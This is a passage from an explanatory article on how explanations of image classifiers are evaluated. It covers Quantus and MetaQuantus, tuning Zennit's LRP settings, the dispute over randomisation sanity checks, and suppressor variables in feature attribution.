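Quantus prints a warning when a user sets up a metric. For pixel-flipping, it warns that the result is likely to depend on the replacement value. Users can list all of a metric's settings and replace supporting functions, such as the one that removes features, with their own. They can also run the same metric under several settings in one call, because Quantus treats each version as a separate metric.

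Users choose the settings, and a sensible choice depends on the data. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that black is a poor replacement value for pixels in pictures with a black background. The gap on the left side of a handwritten 3 may distinguish it from an 8, but painting the gap black doesn't change the picture because the gap is already black.

Quantus lists two other settings that often matter: whether to normalise the scores and whether to ignore their signs. Signs are especially important for LRP, whose scores can be negative. The example call in the Quantus paper takes absolute values, so a pixel with a score of −2 is removed before a pixel with a score of 1. Removing the first pixel should raise the output, because its negative score marks evidence against the class. An attribution that correctly identified such evidence could therefore do worse on the test.

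The guidelines also recommend scoring a random attribution as a control. If a supposedly good method doesn't score better than the control, either the method or the metric is failing. According to the guidelines, most metrics of this kind also ignore interactions between features. Suppose a model recognises a bicycle if either wheel is visible. Removing one wheel has no effect, so the first part of the curve stays flat even though the attribution correctly highlighted both wheels.

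Published scores should come with the Quantus version number as well as the settings. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.0 changed the default way of normalising attributions because the old one treated positive and negative scores differently. The same line of code could therefore give different results before and after the update. Version 0.6.0 replaced the code for pixel-flipping and four other metrics with faster versions that process many inputs at once. The developers checked the new versions against the old ones, but they say that the metrics' inventors have not verified any of Quantus's implementations.

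### Tuning Zennit's attributions

Pahde and colleagues computed attributions with Zennit and scored them with Quantus, initially to find out whether canonizers help. They tested four kinds of image classifier on pictures from 50 ImageNet classes. The table shows their results for one composite, EpsilonPlus, with and without canonizers.

| Model | Faithfulness (high is good) | Localisation (high is good) | Sensitivity to small input changes (low is good) |
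|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

Canonization improved localisation for all four models. It improved faithfulness for three of them, most of all for DenseNet. But it made the attributions less stable for every model except DenseNet. That loss of stability isn't a good reason to leave the canonizers out, since an attribution can be stable and wrong. The benefit also depends on the composite. With an alpha-beta composite on EfficientNet, canonization lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20.

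The same experiment shows why one metric is not enough. Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to LRP's z-plus rule, had good localisation scores on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, meaning that its attributions were on the object. But the attributions were almost the same whichever class it was supposed to explain, with a similarity between 0.97 and 1.00 on the Random Logit Test for these models.

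Pahde and colleagues then used Quantus to search for better LRP settings. They divided the layers of a VGG-13 into four groups and tried six values of gamma, from 0 to 10, in each group. They tested every combination with and without canonizers, for a total of 2,592 configurations. Robustness depended mainly on gamma in the earliest layers, while the Random Logit Test results depended mainly on gamma in the final dense layers. Faithfulness, localisation and complexity each had a different best configuration, but all three improved with a high gamma in the earliest layers, where high values reduced the noise in the heatmaps.

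The search gives users a better basis for choosing gamma than looking at a few heatmaps. It doesn't identify a single best configuration, because users still have to decide which metric matters most. All the faithfulness scores also used blurring as the replacement. Given what Wickstrøm and colleagues found when they switched to blurring, another replacement might have favoured different values of gamma.

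### Use of the six groups

Wickstrøm and colleagues sort metrics into the same six groups as Quantus, and Pahde and colleagues use five of them. Both teams include people who worked on Quantus, so this is weak evidence of its influence elsewhere. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews research from January 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of data, such as pictures and text. It found that methods for evaluating explanations were largely unsystematic and inconsistent. Quantus had been public for only the last two years of that period, and its early versions were mainly for image classifiers, so the review is not a fair test of whether the toolkit has changed practice. But it shows that the lack of standard evaluation that Hedström and colleagues described in 2022 was still a problem in this part of the field.

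## Whether the scores can be trusted

Researchers can't check directly whether a metric gives good scores to good attributions, because there is usually no known correct explanation. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, including Lapuschkin, call this the "Challenge of Unverifiability" in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023). They point out that artificial datasets help only partly, because the people who build them know which features should matter but not which ones the model uses.

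Researchers can compare the metrics with each other, but metrics meant to measure the same property can disagree. Hedström and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. They computed attributions with Gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer and produces coarse heatmaps. Then they scored the attributions with pixel-flipping and Faithfulness Correlation, both meant to measure faithfulness. One metric ranked Gradient first and the other ranked it last, and nothing in the scores shows which is right.

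### Testing the metrics with MetaQuantus

The same paper introduces MetaQuantus, a software library that tests whether a metric behaves consistently. It adds noise to the input or the model's weights and looks at what happens to the metric's scores. If the noise is too weak to change the model's prediction, the scores should stay about the same. If it is strong enough to change the predicted class, the scores should get clearly worse. MetaQuantus then averages four numbers:

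$$MC = \frac{1}{4}\left(p_{\text{weak}} + (1 - p_{\text{strong}}) + r_{\text{weak}} + r_{\text{strong}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{weak}}$ and $p_{\text{strong}}$ are average p-values from a statistical test that compares the scores before and after the noise. A low p-value means the noise shifted the scores systematically. $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share of attribution methods that keep their rank under weak noise, and $r_{\text{strong}}$ is the share of scores that get worse under strong noise.

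Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet, with three attribution methods to rank:

| Metric | Group | MetaQuantus average |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | Faithfulness | 0.698 |
| Parameter randomisation test | Randomisation | 0.697 |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | 0.615 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Robustness | 0.610 |
| Random Logit Test | Randomisation | 0.604 |
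| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Localisation | 0.580 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.562 |
| Pointing Game | Localisation | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | 0.480 |

No metric reaches 1, the stated optimum, but a good metric normally couldn't. If weak noise has no systematic effect on the scores, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. An otherwise perfect metric would then get (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.875. To get 1, its scores would have to stay exactly the same under weak noise, or the increases and decreases would have to cancel out every time. Pixel-flipping gets about 0.52 on this component, so it has little to gain there. The Pointing Game gets 0.69 with noise on the input and 0.87 with noise on the weights, probably because its only possible results are hit and miss, and weak noise rarely changes one to the other.

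The scale effectively starts at 0.46, the average score of a metric that returned random numbers. Such a metric would get about 0.5 on three of the components and, with three methods to rank, about a third on the ranking component. Faithfulness Correlation scores barely above 0.46. Under noise too weak to change a prediction, it gave a method the same rank as before only about a third of the time, as expected by chance. Pixel-flipping and the parameter randomisation test score a little over halfway between 0.46 and 0.875.

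Even a high average would only show that a metric is consistent. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) borrow a distinction from psychological testing, where a test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Hedström and colleagues say much the same about their own library. The MetaQuantus results are therefore a good reason to distrust Faithfulness Correlation, at least with these settings, but they can't show that pixel-flipping is valid.

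### The dispute over random weights

The parameter randomisation test has the second-highest average in the table, yet Lapuschkin and several of his colleagues reject it as a way to rank attribution methods.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to catch attribution methods that ignore the model. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an attribution that describes the network should change a lot when random weights replace the learned ones. The researchers randomised one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared each new attribution with the original. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their attributions changed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient travels back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps also looked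 much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. This strongly supports the Berlin group's view that a convincing heatmap proves little.

Some of the results depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute scores still correlated with the original ones. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

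LRP also does badly on this test. Binder, Weber and colleagues, including Lapuschkin, replied in 2023 with *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The paper starts from conflicting results on three image classifiers, where LRP and Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradient-based methods on the randomisation test but clearly better on a test related to pixel-flipping, which replaces regions of the picture with a blurred copy.

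Part of their explanation is that the randomisation test favours noise. It usually compares two attributions with a measure called structural similarity, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two attributions within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. Two attributions with a covariance of 0.5 get a factor of about 0.5, while two sets of unrelated random numbers, whose covariance is about 0, get about 0.005. Since low similarity counts as success, random numbers unrelated to the model get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so the score can't show whether a gradient method passes because it depends on the weights or just because it is noisy.

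Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful attribution shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are random. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so the grass should stay irrelevant. Neurons that were very active before will usually still dominate. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a neuron with random weights. When the active group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, may hardly change. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes and the LRP heatmap both stayed close to the originals.

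The inventors of LRP have a stake in which tests are used to judge explanations. Five of the paper's six authors introduced both LRP and pixel-flipping, an earlier form of the test on which LRP does well. That comparison is the weakest part of their case because they replaced pixels by blurring, and Wickstrøm and colleagues later found that switching to blurring could move LRP from last place to first.

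The argument about noise is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on LRP and anyone can check it by running the test on random numbers. The argument about intact layers is also sound, but it mainly applies to networks that are still partly trained, so it is less convincing as a defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose explanations barely changed when no learned weights were left.

Researchers outside the group have found other problems with the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the result depends on the data. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on pictures they built with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

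Binder and colleagues accept that an attribution should change when the weights do, and they would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. But they reject the idea that a bigger change means a better method. The test's high MetaQuantus average doesn't count against them, because a test that always gives noisy attributions a good score is still consistent.

### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues, again including Lapuschkin, tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). They proposed two new versions, both of which are in Quantus.

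Smooth MPRT reduces the noise in attributions by averaging them over, for example, 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture. It does this for both the original model and the randomised one, then compares the averages. As Binder and colleagues would predict, gradient-based methods did worse on this version, while LRP with the z-plus rule hardly changed. But the effect was small. The largest gap in similarity between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The researchers had randomised these networks from the input upwards, so intact early layers can't explain the remaining gap. Either averaging 50 copies leaves most of the noise in place, or noise was never the main reason the methods differed.

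Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two attributions directly. It sorts the scores of each attribution into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. It then measures how much the entropy rises when all the weights become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original attribution and $\hat{e}$ is the one for the random model. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The entropy should rise because a network without learned structure is expected to produce a more disorderly attribution. This version needs only two attributions per picture, and attributions made of random numbers no longer score well, because their entropy is about the same before and after the model is randomized.

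The researchers used the test to compare ten attribution methods on four combinations of model and dataset. No method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, now ranked above plain gradients. In some settings, LRP-epsilon, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked below a random attribution included as a control, although by small margins. This raises doubts about the test as well as the methods, since a good test should rank a random attribution last.

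In MetaQuantus, one of the two new versions came first in all 16 comparisons with the original test. The improvement is modest, though, with average scores of 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original.

### Large comparisons by outside researchers

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, scoring 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, 7,560 combinations in all. For each method, they tested whether the metrics for one property, such as faithfulness, agreed on the method's rank more than random rankings would. For Occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, the metrics agreed more than chance in only about 27% of cases on image data. They did so in most cases for three methods based on Shapley values, a game theory concept for dividing a payoff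 fairly among players.

LRP did badly on most of the faithfulness metrics for image data, ranking between 11th and 16th of 17 on ten of them and first on the other. This result matches some earlier studies of LRP's faithfulness and contradicts others. The setup may partly explain the low ranks. Klein and colleagues combined results from two convolutional networks and a transformer, and on the transformer they could only use a version of LRP that didn't conserve relevance.

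LRP did better in another outside study, *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024), which compared eight methods on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Two of its tests, Deletion and ROAD, remove the highest-ranked pixels and measure the effect on the output; ROAD fills the removed pixels with estimates from their neighbours. LRP came second on Deletion and third on ROAD. Integrated Gradients had the best Deletion score, 0.059, but the second-worst ROAD score, 0.292. So a claim about whether LRP is faithful means little unless it specifies the network and the metric.

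Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods on each one and reporting how far the ranks differ. However, many of their faithfulness metrics remove or restore features and measure how the output changes, so averaging them counts much the same assumption several times. If that assumption is wrong, agreement between the metrics won't reveal it.

Hedström and Höhne, who co-wrote Quantus, have since worked with Eiras-Franco on making single scores easier to interpret. A pixel-flipping score of 0.4, for example, may be excellent for one picture and mediocre for another. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) therefore scores each attribution twice, once as it is and once with the order of its features reversed, and takes the difference. If the order hardly matters for a picture, the difference is close to zero.

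They checked this on two small data tables by scoring every possible order of the features, more than 3.6 million orders for the larger table. On that table, the new score ranked 85% of pairs of attributions in the same order as plain pixel-flipping did. The usual alternative, comparing with random attributions, needed more than six random attributions to do as well. In one of two tests on image classifiers, pixel-flipping got a MetaQuantus average of 0.801 using the reversed attribution and 0.579 using a random one, against a practical ceiling of 0.875. The method barely improved Faithfulness Correlation, which was too unstable to benefit.

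### What an attribution can establish

Some critics doubt that better metrics would solve the problem, because researchers haven't agreed on what a correct attribution is. One obvious approach is to write down rules that any attribution should obey. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) examine three popular ones: the scores must pass the completeness test from the previous section, a feature that never affects the output must get zero, and the attribution for a sum of two models must be the sum of their attributions. They prove that, for a linear model, the only attribution that obeys all three is each feature's weight times its distance from the reference input.

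For other smooth models, any attribution that satisfies the rules equals a gradient-based formula of this kind plus a remainder. If the attribution is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. The bound on the remainder grows with the number of features, so for a photograph it may still allow very different attributions. The rules therefore determine the attribution in easy cases but may not do so for the networks that people most want to explain.

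*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2026) makes the most serious objection. It argues that attribution methods regularly highlight features unrelated to what the model is meant to predict, and that faithfulness metrics give these explanations good scores.

In one of their examples, a model has to predict a quantity $y$ from two features. The feature $x_1$ equals $y - x_2$, and $x_2$ is a disturbance unrelated to $y$. The best model adds the two features, which removes the disturbance and leaves $y$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Age can be one in medicine. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, a model may still need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high for that patient.

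Suppose $y$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 3, so $x_1$ is −2. LRP-0 gives $x_1$ a score of −2 and $x_2$ a score of 3, so the unrelated feature gets the higher score. Pixel-flipping doesn't detect this problem. With a replacement value of 0, removing $x_2$ first gives outputs of 1, −2 and 0, which total −1. Removing $x_1$ first gives 1, 3 and 0, which total 4. A lower total is better, so the attribution that ranks $x_2$ first scores better on the test. Comparing it with a reversed attribution doesn't reveal the problem either, because that only shows that its total is 5 points lower than the total for the opposite order.

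Other explanation methods share this property with LRP. Haufe and colleagues list Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values among them, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the formulas for a simple two-feature problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. One of the critics, Klaus-Robert Müller, co-authored both LRP and Zennit. He is also an author of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an early benchmark on which many popular methods did poorly because of this property.

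The two sides mean different things by a correct attribution. Hedström and colleagues think only perfect knowledge of the model would provide one. By that standard, the high score for $x_2$ is not a mistake, because the model uses $x_2$ and would fail without it. Haufe and colleagues want a high score to mean that the feature is statistically related to the target, because people read heatmaps that way. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature, such as a biased test score. The attribution could look the same in both cases. Someone who only wants to know which inputs enter the calculation needs only the attribution, but an auditor deciding whether the model is unfair also needs to know how the features are related in the data. Haufe and colleagues would therefore first test methods on artificial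 data with known relationships, then use Quantus to test secondary properties such as robustness.

The group's discovery about the horse pictures holds up against this objection because the researchers also checked how common the copyright notice was on those pictures. An attribution doesn't contain this kind of evidence about the data. The researchers' tests with edited pictures would not alone have ruled out a suppressor, since changing $x_2$ on its own also changes the output in the example above.
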